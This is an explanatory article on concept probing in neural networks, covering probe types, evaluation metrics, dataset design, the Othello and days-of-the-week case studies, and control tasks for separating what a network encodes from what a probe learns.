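# Concept probing of neural network layers: telling task performance apart from alignment with human categories

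## What a concept probe measures

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer of an already trained neural network. It tests whether they can detect a property that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or a pair of bishops in a chess position, from those activations. The method dates from the mid-2010s and is now one of the most widely used tools for studying what networks represent. Its result is a single number, usually an accuracy, and most of the disputes about probing concern what researchers can conclude from it.

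### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. A photograph enters as a list of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. The first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The second layer does the same to the resulting list, using its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces an answer such as "zebra". Training adjusts the weights over many examples until most answers are right.

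A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input. Unlike the network's weights, they change with every input. A layer's activations can be treated as a vector, the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation. These spaces are large. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The main trunk of its network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, so a single chess position becomes 20 points, each in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

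Layers near the input are called early, and layers near the output are called late. In image networks, early and late layers tend to respond to different things. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the layers of an image classifier respond to. They found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

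Researchers probe a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. They run inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a separate classifier on those activations without updating the network.

### A probe worked by hand

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a user-specified function of the network's input. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. Each value can be computed from the chess position alone, without looking inside the network. Nobody can write a comparable formula for stripes, so people label each picture instead. Barez and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units for which people have no name. A probe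 cannot search for these unnamed units, because somebody has to supply the labels first.

In this example, a layer has only two activations, and four pictures produce the values below. The linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and classifies a picture as striped if the total is above zero.

| Picture | Activations | Striped? | Score with weights (1, 0), *b* = −2.5 | Score with weights (1, 1), *b* = −4.5 |
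|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (4, 1) | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tabby cat | (2, 3) | yes | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Horse | (3, 1) | no | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| White mug | (1, 3) | no | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With weights (1, 0), the probe uses only the first activation. It classifies the zebra and the mug correctly and the other two incorrectly, an accuracy of 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Training the probe means searching for better weights, and with (1, 1) it classifies all four correctly. No cut-off on either activation alone would do that. The information about stripes is in the combination of the two activations, which is one reason researchers probe whole layers and not only single units.

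The boundary of the better probe is the line on which the two activations add up to 4.5. The weight vector (1, 1), called the concept direction, is perpendicular to that line, so moving a point along the vector raises its score, while moving it along the line leaves the score unchanged. With 16,384 activations, the boundary is a high-dimensional flat surface, but the arithmetic is the same. Many probes also use a function to convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of about 0.62.

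The probe's perfect score on the four pictures used to set its weights is weak evidence that it will classify new pictures correctly. A striped shirt with activations (2, 2), for example, would score −0.5, and the probe would get it wrong. Researchers therefore report accuracy on examples kept out of training. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes for graded concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative positions, so that blind guessing would score 50 per cent.

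### AUROC and the false positive rate

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe's performance when the concept is rare. If ten photographs in 10,000 contain stripes, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Many studies therefore report two other numbers.

A probe for stripes might score three striped photographs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four plain ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags two of the three striped photographs and one of the four plain ones. Its false positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is one in four. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses two of the three striped photographs.

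AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves) does not require choosing a cut-off. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it directly as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. Three striped and four plain photographs make twelve pairs. The striped photograph at 0.9 scores higher than all four plain ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than every plain one except the one at 0.7. The striped photograph therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

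Neither number depends on how common the concept is. Even a false positive rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms among the 10,000 photographs with ten striped ones. If the probe also catches all ten, roughly ten flags in eleven are wrong. For this reason, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other.

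### Where probing came from

The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without changing it. Each probe chose from the same set of classes as the network it was fitted to. The results showed how far through the network its eventual answer became easy to read. They added that other labels would work just as well.

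Language researchers were already using other labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the same approach to images. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as "striped", and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. Kim and colleagues called the resulting weight vector a concept activation vector and used it to measure how sensitive the network's answers are to the concept. They tested colours, textures and other concepts on two widely used image networks, and none of these concepts was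 among the networks' own classes. Some of their experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. They also warned that a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector too, so having a vector does not mean having found a concept.

Alain and Bengio noticed that a layer computes its activations from the layer before it, so it can lose information about the input but never add any. Any information a late layer contains about stripes was already in the raw pixels, yet a linear probe may fail on the pixels and succeed on the late layer. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same kind of data printed out as computer code. The printout holds more information than the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person standing in front of the lion.

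The format of the information therefore changes from layer to layer. A concept is decodable at a layer if a specified kind of probe can predict it from the activations better than specified baselines. The kind of probe matters because information can be present in a form that the probe can't use. For example, an encrypted photograph of a striped object still contains the information about the stripes, but no simple probe would find it.

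### Four questions that come apart

Four separate questions arise for a network that sorts photographs into zebras and horses, with stripes as the concept. The first is whether the network sorts the photographs correctly (task performance). The second is whether a probe can read stripes from a given layer (decodability). The third is whether the probe follows stripes or something that tends to accompany them (concept alignment). The fourth is whether the information about stripes affects the network's answers (use).

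Belinkov's notation gives the task and the probe separate performance scores. The task score depends on the network and its data, and the probe score also depends on the probe and the examples chosen for it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find similar divisions in philosophy and neuroscience, where researchers call an internal state a representation because it carries information, because that information is useful and in a usable format, or because the system actually uses it.

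A network can perform a task well without representing the concept that a probe tests for. Zebras have short, upright manes, and a network could recognize them in nearly every photograph by the mane alone. A probe for stripes, tested on pictures of striped and plain cushions, might then do no better than chance at the network's last layer. A probe can also score well on a network that performs badly. If an engineer scrambled the weights of the last layer, the network's answers would become worthless, but every probe on the earlier layers would score exactly as before.

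Suppose all the zebras in the probe's examples stand on dry grass and all the horses on green. A probe labelled "striped" could reach 98 per cent accuracy on new photographs of the same kind by detecting the colour of the grass. The label would be wrong despite the high accuracy, and only different examples, such as a zebra on a lawn, would expose the mistake. Something similar has happened with language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that did poorly on negated statements, which suggests that they had picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

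A probe may also detect stripes accurately in a network that does not use them. Suppose an early layer computes stripes along with many other textures, and every later layer uses only the mane. Removing the stripes from the activations would leave every answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover" from earlier processing. Belinkov describes a similar experiment, in which he and two colleagues prepared training data where a property of the sentences had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the network's activations. High accuracy also does not show which properties matter more than others. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a network's activations in 2021, measured the damage, and found that a property's probing accuracy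 need not correlate with its importance for the task.

A network can depend on a concept that a given probe fails to find, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose two striped pictures produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two plain ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A straight line can classify at most three of the four correctly. But the next layer can add the two activations and take the absolute value, which gives 2 for both striped pictures and 0 for both plain ones, and the network can base its answer entirely on that value. Real networks show milder versions of this problem. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a probe with curved boundaries recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, in several languages.

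## Choosing the examples and the type of probe

A probe may fail because the network does not encode the concept or because of decisions the researcher made before fitting the probe. The first decision is how to define the concept. When no formula can compute it, as with envy, people have to agree on a written definition before they can label examples, and careful readers will still disagree about some sentences.

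### Collecting and balancing the examples

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used sets of short passages to probe language models, which are networks trained to continue a text, for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wanted the passages with a concept (positive) and without it (negative) to differ in nothing else, so they cut 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. A language model then wrote a new positive and a new negative passage with the structure of a given template. In one template, a Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. In the positive version, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and in the negative version, Sarah posts that the followers need to see something. Both are quotations followed by the speaker's name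 and manner. If only the positive passages had been quotations, a probe could have scored well by detecting quotation marks.

The model did not always follow its prompt, so Abdelwahab and colleagues had a second prompted model relabel every passage. They revised the second model's prompt until its labels matched human labels on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 passages, and they kept only the pairs in which it gave the two passages opposite labels. Each set therefore has as many negatives as positives, built on the same templates. The sets contain between 8,296 and 15,350 passages. Some wrong labels probably remain, and reproducing the labelling model's mistakes raises a probe's score.

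In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) built a set of snake examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The positives came from its 17 snake classes, and the negatives were an equal number of random other pictures. Random negatives take little effort to collect, but they make an easy test, because a probe might separate snakes from the average photograph by detecting scales or leaf litter. Pictures of lizards and coiled ropes would make a harder one. The examples also need to resemble the inputs that the conclusion will be about. Konz and colleagues had first tried Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with concepts, but probes trained on it did not generalise well to ImageNet photographs.

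### Choosing which activations to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes one vector per token, so the researcher has to pick one vector or combine them. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried the last token's vector and the average of all the vectors. In the models they studied, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole passage. Before the first layer, it reflects only the last token, often a full stop, and probes there scored close to 50 per cent. In the model they report on most fully, probes scored well above that at every later layer. The average is a less clean test of what the network has computed, because it includes every word of the passage even before the first layer, and a probe can exploit the vocabulary alone.

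Many image networks compute a grid of vectors at each layer, one for each region of the picture. Averaging over the grid produces a short vector but loses the location of the stripes. Joining all the vectors end to end keeps the location but gives the probe many more weights to fit. The choice depends on the concept. In the chess network, each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, and averaging over the squares would destroy most of the information about where the pieces are.

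### Keeping the test examples separate

Held-out examples are a fair test only if they differ from the training examples in the relevant respect, such as their template or source document. If 50 passages share a template and the researcher splits them at random, both sets will contain that template, and the probe can score higher by recognising it. Assigning each template, document or film entirely to one side of the split prevents this. The two members of a matched pair also belong on the same side.

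Choosing a layer or a penalty by looking at test scores causes a similar leak, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70 per cent of their passages for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for the test. With such a split, researchers can choose the layer and penalty using the validation examples and use the test examples only at the end.

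### How many examples a probe needs

Suppose a researcher has 300 passages, reads a layer with 4,096 activations, and labels the passages by tossing a coin. A linear probe reproduces those labels if it satisfies 300 equations, each setting its score for one passage to +1 or −1. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and a constant), so the equations have infinitely many solutions whichever way the coins fell, as long as no passage's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two, unless the three lie in a row, but it can't separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. In general, a linear probe with *d* activations can fit every possible labelling of *d* + 1 points, unless the points are specially arranged. Even with twice as many points, 8,194 in this example, it can fit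 half of all possible labellings.

Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples is therefore guaranteed and shows nothing about the concept. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing data sets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, with no agreed method for choosing the size. They proposed one based on a textbook bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the fitted probe differs from that of the best possible probe of the same kind by at most

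√( 2 ln(2K/δ) / n )

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of different probes that the computer can store. For 4,096 activations and a δ of one in 100 million, Zhu and colleagues calculated that a margin of five percentage points requires about 40,000 examples. However, they took K to be 2³² × 4,097, which counts the probes that result from changing one weight at a time. The weights can all change together, so K should be 2³² to the power of 4,097, and the formula then requires about 73 million examples.

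Bounds like this cover the worst case. Real probes need far less data, partly because the useful information often lies in a few directions. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed their activations until the probe had fewer than 80 weights and still got good accuracy. The pilot study is the more useful part of the proposal by Zhu and colleagues. To compare two probes, a researcher fits both to a small sample, takes half the difference between their scores as the margin, and solves for n. In their case studies, the recommended sizes gave a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They also trained probes on subsets of between 128 and 32,768 examples per class. Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of examples per class shows whether more data would help.

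The test set needs to be large enough too. If a probe's true accuracy is 90 per cent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.7 percentage points on 20 examples and 0.9 on 1,000. Konz and colleagues had only 20 validation pictures for their second concept, a transition from fine detail to a smooth area. When they removed up to 10,000 influential pictures from the training data and retrained the network, the probe's score did not change, which they attributed to the small validation set.

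### Four kinds of probe

In the formulas below, h is the vector of activations, w the vector of weights, b a constant, and y the label, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The product w·h is the weighted sum.

**Logistic regression** converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ Σ wⱼ²

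The first sum runs over the examples and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The second runs over the weights and keeps them small. Without the second sum, the weights would grow without limit on separable data, because doubling them makes every correct answer more confident. Logistic regression is the usual default. It accounts for how the activations vary together, and only λ needs tuning.

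**Difference of means** needs no search. If m₁ is the average activation vector of the positive examples and m₀ that of the negative ones, then

w = m₁ − m₀ and b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2

This probe is fast and stable with few examples, and it has no settings to tune, but it does badly on the four pictures from the worked example. The zebra (4, 1) and the tabby cat (2, 3) average (3, 2), and the horse (3, 1) and the mug (1, 3) average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (1, 0), with b = −2.5, which gives the same probe that got two of the four pictures wrong. Within each class, one activation rises as the other falls, and this variation is larger than the difference between the averages. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the variation within the classes. This turns the direction to almost exactly (1, 1), which classifies all four pictures correctly.

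**Sparse regression** uses the same loss as logistic regression but replaces the squared penalty with an L1 penalty, λ Σ |wⱼ|. A squared penalty hardly affects small weights, but the L1 penalty shrinks them as strongly as large ones, so it drives many of them to exactly zero. A researcher can then inspect the few activations with nonzero weights one by one. If two activations carry the same information, though, the probe may keep either, so a zero weight does not show that an activation is irrelevant. Konz and colleagues set the number of nonzero weights directly. Halfway through training, they kept the *k* largest weights, fixed the rest at zero and continued training. These probes detected both concepts to some extent, but much less accurately than probes that used every activation.

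**A one-hidden-layer probe** is a small neural network:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·ReLU(Uh + c) + b)))

Here U is a table of weights with one row per hidden unit, c and v are vectors with one entry per hidden unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units are enough to separate the striped and plain pictures in the earlier example, which no straight line could do. One unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and the other ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), and their sum is the absolute value of h₁ + h₂, which tells the two groups apart. With 4,096 activations and 20 hidden units, this probe has 81,961 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. It can therefore memorise arbitrary labels more easily, so its accuracy should be compared with a stricter baseline.

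### The Othello case

Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear probes most closely on a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change many squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model with 512 activations per token on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from the previous ones, each given as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that excluded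 all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent, so the network had not just memorised whole games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board. A probe classified each square as black, white or empty. Always choosing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent they had on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, but on the random network their error never fell below 25.4 per cent. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

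In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The linear probes now worked almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
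|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. If the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the same pattern as in the example with two hidden units, and no flat boundary can separate the two colours. The network had a simple code for ownership, but to predict black or white, the probe had to multiply ownership by whose turn it was.

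Even the 25 per cent error rate makes the linear probe look better at identifying colour than it was. Li and colleagues pointed out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves. A probe that gets this right and guesses the colour of every disc at random is correct on the 53 per cent of squares that are empty and on half of the rest, about 76 per cent in all. The linear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 75 per cent. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) uses the term "floor" for the score that simple inputs already allow, and recommends comparing every probe score with it. Garg re-examines four well-known probing claims in this way, including the Othello result.

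Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so positions from the same game could end up in both the training and test sets. Nanda and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 held-out games, so such overlap cannot account for the 0.4 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues say the episode illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People see black and white discs, but the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and the rules are the same for both once each disc is classed as the current player's or the opponent's. A poor linear result can therefore mean that the researcher chose a category the network does not use, even though it encodes a closely related one. Whether a code counts as linear also depends on which quantity people regard as natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects, as Newton's law of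 gravity requires. The neuron would encode distance nonlinearly, even though its code for distance squared is linear.

This lesson could become an excuse to keep changing the labels until a probe succeeds. A researcher who does that will eventually find some that work, so the new labels need support from outside the probe. Nanda and colleagues found such support in the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. They also edited the activations by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours", which changed the network's predictions to fit the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions per position from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with a more elaborate method. Later work found the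 same encoding in other networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe for ownership succeeds even on a network with a single layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on several variants of the game, although probes are less accurate when one network has learned more than one variant.

### Linear codes and their exceptions

The Othello result encouraged the broader linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 612 papers that used the term by December 2025. It separates a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but the weak form is much harder to refute. Finding a linear code for one concept in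 one model is no evidence about other concepts or other models.

One counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that learned to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest, with 48 or 64 activations, stored each token in the size of a vector rather than its direction. The resulting layers are nested like an onion's, and any straight direction cuts across several of them. Networks with 128 or more activations stored the tokens in separate flat subspaces, as the hypothesis predicts, so limited space may partly explain the exception.

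A linear probe can also succeed where the network has no particular linear organisation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation into a small untrained network. Once the network had about 100 activations, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, because a weighted sum of enough random curves can approximate nearly any smooth function. They then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers could predict linearly. The share was about 20 per cent in the untrained network with 1,024 activations, 78 per cent in a network of the same size trained to output the two numbers, and 99 per cent when training also penalised large weights. Six widely used image networks fell between these extremes. A successful linear probe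 therefore shows that a concept can be read out linearly, but the concept may account for only a small part of what the layer encodes.

### Days of the week

In large language models, the best-known challenge to one-direction codes comes from calendar concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that do not break down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. A circle cannot be split in either way, since a point's horizontal position limits where it can be vertically.

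They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Grouping similar directions revealed planes in which the days of the week, and likewise the months, lay in calendar order around a circle. To find such a circle at a given layer, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe with two outputs. If the days have numbers α from 0 to 6, the target for each day is the point

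( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

Each output is a weighted sum, so the code is linear in one sense. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this, and object only to the claim that every feature needs just one direction. If Monday is day 0, the first output is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Another direction could separate those two days, but no single direction can keep all seven pairs of neighbouring days equally close. Seven yes-or-no linear probes, one per day, could all succeed without revealing that the days form a circle, because a straight line can cut off any one corner of a heptagon.

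Engels and colleagues then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly. When they moved the point on the circle from one day to another in the early layers, the answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced all the activations at that layer. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the point slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represented time continuously.

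Two replies from 2026 accept that the circle exists but dispute what it means. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days on the circle have any meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours. They also examined tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in the name of a day. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the activations fell into seven clusters.

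Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that days are themselves discrete, so the result may not apply to a concept such as colour. The circular formula describes the arrangement of the days well, but an output halfway between Monday and Tuesday does not show that the model represents a time between the two days.

The second reply concerns the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving around a circle of twelve. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February", and copying in the other direction often produced 14. Engels and colleagues' experiments are compatible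 with this account, because changing the stored month or day changes the answer however the model then does the arithmetic.

Feucht and colleagues also fitted circular probes at two positions. At the word for the month or day, they found the calendar circle throughout the network. At the last token, the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but they could not reliably find the calendar circle there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, they found a set of circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, the periods of ordinary decimal numbers. A probe for a twelve-month circle would therefore have failed at the layer where the network was computing the answer.

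## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score highly either because the activations encode the concept in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe has learned to infer the concept from other information. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Even if a layer records only which word is at each position, and not its part of speech, the probe can score well by learning from its training labels that "dog" is usually a noun.

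Stronger probes make it harder to tell what the network encodes from what the probe learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

### What "encodes" can mean

In information theory, the mutual information between a label T and activations R is

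I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can lose information but never add any follows from the data processing inequality, which states that applying a function to R can never increase this quantity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By this measure, a language model does no better than a list that gives every sentence its own whole number, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing*.

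Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with a limited one. They first choose a set V of permitted probes, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is then the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any permitted probe can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(T) is the same quantity for probes that ignore the activations. The usable information is the difference:

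I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

For the four pictures that no straight line could separate, each label takes 1 bit to encode without the activations. It still takes 1 bit with the best linear probe, which can only give every picture a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero. After the next layer adds the two activations and takes the absolute value, a linear probe can predict the labels with near certainty. The usable information therefore rises to 1 bit, even though the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

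A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can make existing information easier for a probe to use. In this sense, "encodes" means "decodable", so anyone who claims that a layer encodes a concept has to specify the kind of probe.

### Building a control task

Even a limited reader can memorise. Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a second task with arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they build this control task as follows:

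1. List every distinct word in the texts.
2. Draw a tag at random for each word, keeping the tags about as frequent as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run".
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and test it on other sentences.
5. Subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

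Nothing about English makes "run" an adjective, so the network cannot have learned this tag. The probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. It has a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context and two further layers that take context into account. These are their results for the first of the two contextual layers, in per cent:

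| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the arbitrary ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored more than half of the lost selectivity and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Ten units can capture the general patterns that real tags follow, but not arbitrary tags for thousands of words. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it left selectivity at 4.1.

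A probe's result may be correct even if its selectivity is low. In a harder task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3 per cent, and a simpler one without a hidden layer scored 89.0. The nonlinear probe's selectivity was −0.7, partly because the control task was easy, with each word assigned one of only three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may be worth using here, since the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

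### Which ELMo layer encodes parts of speech better?

Several earlier studies found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. However, probes on the second layer are more selective. The table shows the linear probe's results, including those for an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
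|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer's lead of 5.4 points comes entirely from its lower score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Their explanation is a reason to doubt the first layer's small lead in accuracy, but it is not evidence that the second layer encodes more grammatical information.

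Two years later, Hewitt and colleagues tested this explanation directly. The usual way to allow for word identity is to subtract the score of a probe that sees only the word vectors. However, this penalises a layer for anything it has dropped. A layer that held only the tags of ambiguous words would score below the word vectors, even though everything in it was new. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the word vector B to both probes and compute

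score(B and h together) − score(B and a vector of zeros)

where h is the layer's activations. This difference is the usable information that the layer adds to the word vector. With 17 broad tags, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap halved, as the explanation predicts, but the first layer stayed ahead, so the reversal in selectivity did not survive a more direct test.

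### What the control score depends on

The ELMo result points to a broader weakness in selectivity, which treats the control score as a property of the probe even though it also depends on the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, accuracy on the control tags fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for a nonlinear probe and from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for a linear one, whereas a score that depended only on the probe should have changed little.

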